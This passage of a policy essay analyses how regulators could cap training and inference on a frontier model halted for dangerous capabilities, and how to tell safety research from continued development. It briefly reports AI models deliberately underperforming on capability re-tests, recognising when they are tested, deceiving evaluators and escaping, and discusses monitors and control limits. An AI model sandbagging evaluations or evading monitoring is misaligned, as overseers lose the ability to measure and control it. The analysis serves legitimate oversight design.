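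They applied this to published results on more than a dozen techniques. Their study is one of the sources for the 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cite, although many of the individual gains were more than 20-fold. The last column below converts each technique's share of the original compute into FLOP on the illustrative model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of original compute | FLOP at that share |
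|---|---|---|---|
| Training a checker on each step of a solution | About 8 on a mathematics test | 0.001% | 3×10^21 |
| Training a model to answer questions with a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | 3×10^22 |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 3×10^23 |
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 9×10^23 |
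| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 7.5×10^24 |

The number in the InstructGPT row is misleading on its own. It is large because pre-training is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions, so matching a little fine-tuning would take far more compute. It doesn't mean the model became thousands of times more capable. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also found gains above 9 on many tests from asking a model to think step by step, which a training cap would not affect because it needs no training.

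Newer models show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, which it assumes is o1's starting point. It fits a curve to the scores of older GPT models and estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across the models and tests it examines, this multiple ranges from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

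The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. For the illustrative model, 20% would be 6×10^25 FLOP, far above every research cap discussed here except the European third. The lower caps would therefore have stopped developers from doing that training at full scale, though it may have used much less compute.

A cap on training would also miss the part of the gain that comes from longer thinking. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributes roughly half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. This estimate assumes that the model is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement. The largest gains were in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check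 the answer, as it can in hacking.

### How better methods erode a cap

Even a well-chosen cap becomes looser as training methods improve, which is why the MIRI draft lets its thresholds change. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

value of the cap in today's FLOP = cap × *r*^*t*

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar annual factors of about 2.8 (the compute needed halves every eight months), 3 and 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a factor of about 60, or a halving every two months.

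| Yearly improvement | Value of a 10^23 cap after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2×10^23 | 4×10^23 |
| 3× | 3×10^23 | 9×10^23 |
| 10× | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 50× | 5×10^24 | 2.5×10^26 |
| 60× | 6×10^24 | 3.6×10^26 |

In the last row, two years of progress would make the cap equivalent to more than the illustrative model's entire original training. That is probably too pessimistic. The estimate of 60 comes from finding the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, then averaging the trends with weights the author chose by judgment. A commenter on the same post on LessWrong, a discussion site, points out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. The author accepts both as important limitations.

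These rates are also hard to apply to a halted model, because they mostly describe the compute needed to train a whole model to a level that others have already reached. A developer doing that can learn from stronger models, but a halted model may be the strongest there is. According to Epoch AI, the existing estimates also don't fully capture post-training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes the data on RL scaling as thin, but says RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

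The cause of the progress matters as much as the rate, because some improvements help only at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If most progress is like this, small research runs will improve more slowly than the headline rates. But better data may explain much of the progress, and it can help even the smallest runs, as it did in the improved version of s1. Improvements in data are therefore probably the greater concern for a research cap.

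If algorithms improve 10× a year, a cap of 10^23 would have to fall to 10^22 after one year to remain equally strict. Keep the Future Human would let an international agency lower its compute limit to offset such improvements, or raise it if that became safe. But a cap that fell this fast would soon exclude ordinary safety experiments, whose compute needs may not fall as fast. Researchers might still need 10^8 tokens to test whether a fix lasts, however much methods for raising capability improve. After two years, a branch cap that began at 10^22 would be down to 10^20, too low for some of the experiments in the table above.

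A cap set as a share of the original training compute would shrink for later models as training methods improve. If better methods let a developer reach the trigger with a tenth of the compute, the next halted model would get a tenth of the research budget. The cap for a model already under a halt would stay the same, because its original compute never changes.

felipecalerof raises a different worry, which is that progress held back by a cap accumulates. While the cap is in force, chips and algorithms continue to improve, and when it ends a developer can make a much larger jump than before. The temptation to cheat grows as well, since breaking the rule brings a bigger reward. felipecalerof would let the caps rise gradually to release some of this pressure. That may suit a policy for slowing the whole industry, but a halt on a particular model has a different purpose. Raising its research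 cap every year would let the developer slowly resume the training that the halt forbids.

It might be better to keep the branch cap near the level that safety experiments need and review it yearly using the branches' results. If a 10^22 run used to leave hacking scores unchanged and now raises them by ten points, the regulator has a reason to lower the cap for that kind of training. Using these results would be more reliable than applying a general rate of progress that could be 2 or 50.

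### Which runs a cap can stop

The caps suggested above, 10^22 FLOP for each branch and 3×10^23 in total, would stop the kinds of post-training that companies use to build new products. RL at DeepSeek's 2025 share would exceed the branch cap about a thousandfold, and repeating the original pre-training would exceed the overall cap a thousandfold. These margins are wide enough that such training would still exceed the caps despite counting errors or even several years of moderate algorithmic progress.

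For small training runs, compute does not distinguish capability training from safety training. Capability training on the s1 examples would take 7×10^19 FLOP on the illustrative model. Each of Chen and colleagues' fixes for deception or sycophancy would take between 6×10^19 and 2×10^20 FLOP. A cap low enough to forbid the s1 training would also forbid most of these fixes.

Lowering the caps would still limit how many small gains a developer could combine. A branch cap of 10^22 allows about 140 runs the size of s1, one after another, and a cap of 10^21 allows 14. Davidson and colleagues give examples of researchers combining several techniques for a larger benefit, but they don't know how much improvement this could produce in total. A regulator could therefore initially cap each branch at 10^21, which is enough for nearly all the individual experiments above, and release the rest of the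 branch's budget only after a capability re-test.

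## How should running the halted model be limited?

Limiting what the developer may do with the halted model's output would probably matter more than limiting how much the developer may run it. The training caps suggested above don't restrict inference, so a developer could stay under them and still run the model for longer on each problem, run thousands of copies at once, train another model on their output, or have them help design a successor. An inference cap could stop the developer from selling the model or using it throughout the company. But a small team could get a lot of help with a successor from fewer tokens than a thorough safety test takes.

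### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Longer reasoning can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, as it did for s1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models date from 2025, so their results don't establish how large the effect would be for a halted model today.

Running many copies helps in a different way. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then for n independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

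A model that breaks into a network in 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is the best case for the attacker. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem may fail the same way every time, and defenders may notice the early failures. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, but for hacking a program can do that.

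The score that triggered the halt applies only to the number of tokens and attempts the testers allowed. A model that failed a test in one attempt might pass it if given a hundred. A capability re-test has to give the branch and the reference copy the same number of tokens and attempts, or the effect of a difference in these limits could be mistaken for an effect of training.

Laws based on training compute can miss these gains, as Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and he thinks regulators would have to interpret that phrase very broadly to cover reasoning systems. He recommends also monitoring inference compute, data and new algorithms. Caputo was writing when pre-training seemed to be giving smaller returns, though other researchers disputed this. His point about inference applies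 to a halted model either way, because the model can benefit from longer runs without more pre-training.

### Outputs as training data

The illustrative halted model could write a training set the size of s1's, 4.7 million tokens, with about 5×10^18 FLOP. A safety test campaign of 10^9 tokens would produce over 200 times as much text, so the developer might be able to select a training set from the test transcripts without running the model again.

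Estimates of how much Chinese companies gain from American models give a rough idea of how much such access helps. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders so closely. Distillation explains only part of that difference, because followers also copy proven methods, train on the same RL environments and read published research. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a gap of three to six months could grow to about nine if curbs on distillation held Chinese companies back further. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. These estimates are for whole companies learning from released products. A few researchers with access to a sealed model could gain much less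 or, if they copied its best reasoning, a good deal more.

Tom's Hardware also notes that hiding a model's chain of thought makes distillation harder. Safety researchers need to read the chain of thought, so their most informative transcripts are also the most useful for training another model. Researchers should keep these transcripts as secure as a branch's weights.

A simple rule would treat any model trained on the halted model's output as a branch, with the same compute cap and re-tests. The rule should also cover any model whose attempts the halted model graded during RL, because its scores determine which attempts the other model learns from, even though it wrote none of the training text.

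The rule needs an exception for monitors, because a program has to train on examples of the halted model's deception to learn to recognise it. A monitor that only scores how suspicious a transcript looks can't learn the model's ability to write code or plan an attack, though a full language model trained on the same transcripts could.

If researchers fine-tune a branch on the halted model's successful attempts, the compute used on all the attempts, including the failures, should count towards the branch's training cap.

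### The halted model as a research assistant

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up the development of new models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed Anthropic's data on compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

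They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

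If that is right, losing the extra AI help would slow Anthropic from twice its old pace to about 1.2 times, a 40% drop. Losing access to a single halted model would slow it less, since staff could return to the previous one.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. The models that sped up the research were internal ones that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express. A halt that banned only release, or only research done by AI on its own, would therefore still allow the use that contributed most to the speed-up. To restrict that use, the halt would have to forbid employees from asking the halted model for code, experiment designs or advice for work on another model's capabilities.

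Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Infobae, the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in real work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In informal polls, employees estimated their own productivity gain at up to 12 times, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

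### Delays from a waiting period and a training pause

AI Futures Project has modelled the effect of making developers wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median delays to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

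| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the model predicts that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

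The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force throughout AI's rapid speedup of its own development. Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain medians from wide distributions. AI Futures Project wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so estimates from people who don't share that view would be useful.

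Postponing pre-training once by 42 days delays dangerous capabilities by about 2 days, while a 14-day wait applied to each new model delays full automation by about 14 days. The comparison is a little unfair because the wait is repeated, but the difference is large. The postponement probably has so little effect because researchers keep improving their data and algorithms in the meantime, so the run starts with a better method.

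A training halt that froze the model's weights but let it keep helping with research would probably resemble the six-week postponement. The developer would lose the improved version of that model, but could use the time and the model's help to prepare a different model. A ban on using the halted model for capability research would work more like a waiting period that lasted as long as the halt.

How much such a ban would achieve depends on whether AI research is short of researchers or of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, though it acknowledges that this is contestable. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. If the assumption is right, the halted model's advice matters less than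 the chips available for testing ideas.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that a company with a tenth as much compute for each of experiments, automated researchers and final training runs would go through the period of rapid AI progress about six times more slowly. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times. Because all three are cut by the same proportion, the estimate doesn't show how much the automated researchers contribute. It does suggest counting their inference as research compute rather than ordinary use.

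### A worked inference budget

The illustrative model uses about 10^12 FLOP per token, so a test campaign of 10^9 tokens takes 10^21 FLOP, and a cap of 10^23 FLOP allows 10^11 tokens. At half their peak speed, 100 H100 chips would finish the campaign in under six hours and reach the cap in about 23 days. Both would take longer in practice, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training.

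The next table assumes 10,000 tokens for each run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, 20,000 for each coding task or search for rare misbehaviour, and 50 tokens a second for each research agent. The last column adds 20% for monitoring.

| Use of the illustrative model | Tokens | FLOP | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario, 180 runs | 1.8×10^6 | 1.8×10^18 | 2.2×10^18 |
| Writing a training set the size of s1's | 4.7×10^6 | 4.7×10^18 | 5.6×10^18 |
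| Fifty research agents for 48 hours | 4.3×10^8 | 4.3×10^20 | 5.2×10^20 |
| Test campaign | 10^9 | 10^21 | 1.2×10^21 |
| OpenAI's simulation with 54,000 coding tasks | 1.1×10^9 | 1.1×10^21 | 1.3×10^21 |
| Search for misbehaviour that occurs once in a million runs | 6×10^10 | 6×10^22 | 7.2×10^22 |

The row with fifty agents matches the size of Chen and colleagues' automated search for safety fixes. Fifty agents looking for ways to make the next model more capable would use the same amount of inference compute. Either search would use less than half as much as an ordinary test campaign, so any inference cap that allowed the testing would also allow the capability research.

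Searching for rare misbehaviour takes by far the most tokens. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − r)^n, so researchers need about 3/r runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 runs, or 6×10^20 FLOP. For one in a million, it is 3 million runs, and for one in 10 million, the search would take six times the 10^23 FLOP cap.

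A cap of 10^23 would still prevent large-scale use. A commercial service with a million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach it in ten days. A thousand employees each using a million tokens a day would reach it in 100 days. But a team of 50 using the same amount per person could work for over five years.

The drafters would also have to define which tokens count toward a cap. Suppose an agent works in 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its transcript at each one. The finished transcript has 100,000 tokens, but if the model reprocesses the whole transcript at every step, it processes about 5 million tokens in total. Most systems avoid this reprocessing by storing earlier calculations. A cap should count all the tokens the model processes, including those it reads.

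### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's 20% estimate applies to the inference it monitors, and Help Net Security notes that the overhead varies between training and evaluation. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all of Astra's inference with tools. A test in which the model only answers written questions might need less monitoring.

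If monitoring counted towards a 10^23 cap, the illustrative model could process about 8.3×10^10 tokens instead of 10^11, so researchers would lose a sixth of their budget by monitoring everything. A separate allowance for monitoring would be better, and inspectors could raise it if a particular study needed closer supervision. However, if a developer uses the halted model to monitor copies of itself, that inference should count towards the main cap, partly because the developer could otherwise label other work as monitoring. Self-monitoring is also a poor way to supervise a model that may be deceptive.

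### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it mainly prevents | Safety research it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Commercial use and company-wide assistance | Searches for very rare misbehaviour |
| Simultaneous copies | Fast or coordinated action by many agents | Studies of whether copies cooperate or cover for one another |
| Length of run | Long projects without human review | Tests for failures that appear only after hours of work |
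| Tool use | Network attacks, escapes and automated experiments | Tests of hacking, sabotage and work as an agent |
| Use of outputs | Training other models and helping to design them | Sharing transcripts and using the model for alignment research |

A limit on simultaneous copies has to count conversations, because one set of weights can serve many at once. A 10^9-token campaign would take a little over two days with 100 conversations running at 50 tokens a second each, and more than three weeks with ten. The limit would delay most studies without ruling them out. Only research on how large numbers of copies behave together would need an exception, and researchers could do some of that work with older models.

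Limiting the length of a run would do more damage. Researchers limited to short runs could miss failures like those of OpenAI's model for long tasks. The limit would also be easy to evade, since one run can save notes that let the next one continue the task. Requiring a person to review each run every few hours would give much of the same protection and still let researchers observe long tasks.

Restrictions on tools are the most urgent after an escape, but they rule out many of the most important tests. After its August pause, OpenAI compromised by restoring a more limited and secure way for its models to run code. Researchers can also replace real websites and networks with simulated ones. A model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would outside, so good results from such tests deserve some suspicion.

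A limit on the use of outputs interferes least with testing, since researchers can run any experiment as long as the results don't go into capability work. It mainly hinders alignment research that uses the halted model as a researcher. If AI assistance speeds up capability work as much as METR estimates, it may speed up alignment work too, and the halted model may be the best assistant available. But a model that triggered a halt by deceiving its evaluators shouldn't design its own tests. Chen and colleagues also showed that an older model can do useful safety work on a stronger one.

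Alignment researchers should therefore normally study the halted model, not use it to do their research. An exemption could still allow its use for narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as looking for holes in the system that contains it. A rule about who inside a company may use a model, and for what, would not be entirely new. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times.

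A regulator could combine the limit on outputs with an inference cap of 10^23 FLOP. It could release 10^22 FLOP at first, which is enough for ten test campaigns. Some studies, such as a search for rare misbehaviour, need more. The regulator could release the rest for these studies once the researchers had stated the rate they wanted to rule out and the number of runs needed.

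## How can safety research be told apart from continued development?

A regulator could judge a research run by its purpose, by its effect on the model, by whether the developer publishes it, or by where the results go. The effect is the best guide to whether a branch should receive more training, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But even a good re-test can miss a modest gain. It also can't measure what the researchers learned, so that has to be covered by rules about publication and where the results go.

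### Purpose

Under a purpose test, researchers state what a run is for, and the regulator permits it if the purpose is safety research. The best argument for this test is that it is simple and can be applied before the run starts, when there is no branch to measure. If false statements carried a serious penalty, the test would probably also stop the most obvious abuses, since few people would sign a form describing a new coding product as alignment research.

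Sorting research by its purpose fails mainly because most research has more than one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to draw the line between safety and capability research. Companies know more about their work than regulators do, and most of that work is probably a mixture of the two.

Other proposals don't settle where the line should be. IFP lists which research activities to slow as an open question, and mentions their speed or the kind of capability involved as possible criteria. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wants companies to do alignment work that doesn't "improve capabilities too much", but doesn't define "too much".

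OpenAI sorts some of its runs by expected effect instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company writes a safety case before any frontier RL run it expects to improve a model's capabilities meaningfully, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This is better than sorting by purpose, because an alignment run that is likely to raise capabilities still gets a safety case. But the company makes the prediction, so a run that raises capabilities unexpectedly would not get one beforehand.

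A statement of purpose would be more useful if it included testable predictions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and a one-page version would suit a small research run. The researchers would state which behaviour they expect to change and why, which capabilities they expect to stay the same, and where they expect the result to hold. A wrong prediction would give the regulator a reason to look at the run before approving another, though it wouldn't prove bad faith.

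### Effect

Under an effect test, training stops if capability re-tests show that a branch outperforms the reference copy. The advantage is that the same rule applies to a disguised product run and to an honest experiment that accidentally makes the model more capable.

The main failure is imprecision. Suppose each model tries *n* tasks once and solves a share *p* of them. If the results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores is roughly:

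margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The table shows what this means for models that solve about half the tasks.

| Tasks | Margin of error | Gain the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points | 2.8 points |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 1.4 points |

A branch that improves at hacking by exactly the margin, which is 10 points with 200 tasks, would still pass about half the time. Failing every branch whose score rises at all would not be a sensible fix, because about half of all unchanged branches would then fail by chance.

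Evaluators can reduce the margin of error by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If the models differ on only 10% of 1,000 tasks, the margin falls from 4.4 percentage points to about 2. The tests also take little compute. Running 5,000 tasks of 20,000 tokens each on both the branch and the reference copy would take 2×10^20 FLOP on the illustrative halted model, or 2% of the first 10^22 FLOP of inference suggested earlier.

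It is harder to write thousands of realistic tasks that the halted model can't already solve. If the reference copy scores 98%, the test has almost no room to show an improvement. Broader measures of capability have wide margins of error too, including METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

The result also depends on which copy evaluators compare each branch with. Suppose ten successive updates each add 3 points, and the test has a 4.4-point margin. If evaluators compare each branch with the one before it, most of the updates will pass and the last branch will be 30 points better than the reference copy. If they compare every branch with the reference copy, they will probably stop the training after the second update.

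These calculations assume that both models perform as well as they can. AI Futures Project considers the possibility that a company trains a model to do badly on tests of AI research skill to avoid stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for such training. A model might also hold back without being trained to. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

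The re-test misses a capability gain if the branch deliberately underperforms. If only the reference copy underperforms, harmless training looks dangerous. If both underperform equally, their scores match and the evaluators learn very little. The evaluators should therefore put the same effort into eliciting each model's full capabilities, including by fine-tuning temporary copies on a few demonstrations.

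### Could perplexity replace the re-test?

Perplexity is a tempting alternative because it doesn't require anyone to write difficult tasks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki proposes it as a common measure for AI companies. The figures he gives are log-perplexities, which are the same kind of loss used in fine-tuning, averaged over *N* tokens of text the model has not seen:

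log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log *p*(correct next token)

Assuming natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. The table converts Pachocki's other figures the same way.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
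| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki would like companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In a policy essay from the same period, OpenAI said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal.

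Different companies' scores are hard to compare, a problem Microsoft's AI chief also raised, according to PYMNTS. This matters much less under a halt, because a branch and its reference copy normally divide text into tokens in the same way and evaluators can give them the same text. Perplexity could therefore be a low-compute way to catch a developer that continued pre-training and called it research, since more pre-training should make the branch better at predicting unfamiliar text. The test text would have to suit the capability that triggered the halt. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which is reasonable for a model that triggered a halt by hacking but much less so for one that triggered it by knowing too much about viruses.

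Perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki concedes, and this problem is still decisive. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity test would have missed most of that progress.

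Small changes in perplexity are also hard to interpret. Perplexity has a floor because some text is unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. A clear fall in a branch's perplexity is therefore a good reason to stop, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that the branch is no more capable.

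### Publication

To avoid judging the purpose of research, AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, or to donate that compute to outside safety non-profits. A company that used the allocation for capability research would pay the whole cost and then give the benefit to its competitors. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding whether it was really safety research.

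The project would introduce this gradually:

- The minimum starts at about 5% of a company's compute, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it effectively went into capabilities.
- Companies publish all results by default, and all code except for approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Researchers can ask auditors for more redactions. The auditors see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress is published.
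- Once the arrangement is producing safety results without too much capability progress, the minimum rises to perhaps 25%.

In its forecasts, AI Futures Project combines the 25% of compute for safety research with a requirement to use 70% for outside customers, which leaves 5% for capability research. It assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. A fifth of the safety compute would then act as capability research, doubling the total. The size of this side effect is assumed, not measured, but even the people proposing the allocation do not expect to separate safety research cleanly from capability research.

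The main drawback of requiring a company to publish everything is that it may keep its newest code and algorithms out of its safety experiments, making the research less relevant to its newest models. The redactions are meant to reduce this problem. The problem would be worse for research on a halted model, because every experiment would study one of the company's newest systems.

The proposal was also designed to slow development, not halt it. For a temporary pause, the project's simplest option is to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The project would like to allow safety research as well, but says this would be more complicated because safety research is hard to separate from capability research.

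A halt also weakens the incentive created by publication. Competitors can copy a published training method but not its effect on the halted model, because only the developer has the weights. If a run makes a branch better at programming, the developer keeps the improved branch, while its rivals get a method that may not work as well on their own models. Publication therefore discourages secret discoveries more than it discourages improving the model itself.

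Publishing everything would be unsafe. The results might include working attacks, prompts that get past the model's refusals, or the training data that restored its knowledge of dangerous viruses. Even harmless-looking transcripts could help others train a model. AI Futures Project considers publication of all AI research more suitable for an international agreement than for the United States alone. It also favors slowing American companies, partly because this would leave Chinese companies with less to distil and steal.

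There is a good case for sharing some of the work, though. Amodei argues that when one company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it, which lowers the risk from the whole industry. The developer could publish its methods, graders and summary results, preferably with a demonstration on an older model, and show the dangerous transcripts only to auditors. But competitors don't benefit from material that only auditors see, so the incentive disappears for the most dangerous part of the research. Evaluators would have to rely on capability re-tests for that part.

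### Destination

The destination test allows a run as long as its products stay out of successor models. The best argument for the test is that it fits the reason for a halt. If the developer can't use a branch's weights, data or training methods to build its next model, an accidental capability gain in that branch does much less to advance development. The test also doesn't require the regulator to know why the researchers did the work.

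Weights are the easiest to contain because the register of branches already covers them. Data is harder to contain because people can copy, shorten or rewrite it. AI Futures Project describes how a company could have an outside firm generate training data and send it back. It proposes making companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. A ban on using the halted model's output would need a similar clause.

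The project warns that during a pause, companies might stockpile generated data for later use. The destination rule would also leave a gap if it ended with the halt, because a developer could spend the halt collecting the model's best transcripts and start training on them the next day. The rule should therefore last as long as the data exists, unless the regulator releases particular datasets.

Methods are the hardest to contain because people remember them. A researcher who learns that one grader works better than another can explain it to a colleague in a minute, with no file to delete and no transfer to log. ChinaTalk mentions parties in San Francisco as one way ideas reach competitors. If rival companies in different countries can learn methods like this, two teams in the same office certainly can. The next team can also learn from failed experiments what not to try, and nobody can prove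 that a team avoided a mistake because of forbidden information.

Separate teams and a delay before staff could move to the next model would slow this down but not stop it. These measures also wouldn't restrict anyone who stole the research. Westover points out that others could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and misuse them even if the company never builds or releases a dangerous model.

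A complete ban on using the methods in later models would also be self-defeating, because the reason to find a better way to train for honesty is to use it on those models. If the rule allowed only safety methods to be reused, the regulator would again have to decide which methods qualify. It would be better to hold back every method until the developer has published it and tested its side effects on an older model. This wouldn't keep ideas secret, but other companies could benefit from them too, and the regulator would know about the side effects before anyone used the method at full scale.

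### When an exemption is too easy to game

AI Futures Project says it would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from a ban on using recent models for AI research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or easy to game. It suggests one alternative is to allow AI-assisted safety research only within the published allocation. For a halted model, the equivalent fallback is a read-only exemption.

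The project has also become more doubtful about relying on expert judgement. In August, it described limits based on risk assessments and safety cases as its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that governments might run it badly. In November, Westover argued on the project's blog against using safety cases to set the pace of development now. He writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies could get official approval for dangerous work, and regulators might favour some companies over others.

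Lifland, also writing for the project, prefers caps on the compute used for AI research. He accepts that governments will face contested decisions about blocking models under any system, but thinks they should have that power because leaving the decision to companies would be worse.

These are good reasons to keep the compute caps even if a developer argues persuasively for a longer run. They are weaker reasons to reject small runs. Evaluators can test, within a known margin of error, the claim that a branch is no better at hacking than the reference copy. That claim is much narrower than the claim that a model is safe, which covers everything the model might do. Westover's objection therefore has more force when a developer asks to end the halt.

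### An honesty run that lengthens reasoning

Suppose researchers use RL to train a branch of the illustrative model to describe its own work accurately. The run uses 2.5×10^8 tokens and 10^21 FLOP, within the first instalment of the branch cap suggested earlier. The branch becomes more honest, but it also spends longer checking its work before it answers. The evaluators run the same 1,000 hacking tasks on the branch, the reference copy, and the reference copy with software that makes it think as long as the branch does. All the results here are invented.

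| Measurement | Reference copy | Honesty branch | Reference copy, longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about its work | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Average reasoning per task | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| Hacking tasks solved | 50% | 54% | 53% |

The run easily passes the purpose test, since the researchers wanted a more honest model and designed the grader to reward honesty. The model did become more honest. If they had been required to predict that hacking scores and reasoning length would stay the same, the longer reasoning would at least have stood out as a departure from that prediction.

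The effect test is less clear. If evaluators compare only the two overall scores, the 4-point gain is within the 4.4-point margin and the branch passes. If they compare the models task by task and find different results on 10% of the tasks, the margin falls to about 2 points and the branch fails. A perplexity test would probably show no change, because the gain came from longer reasoning.

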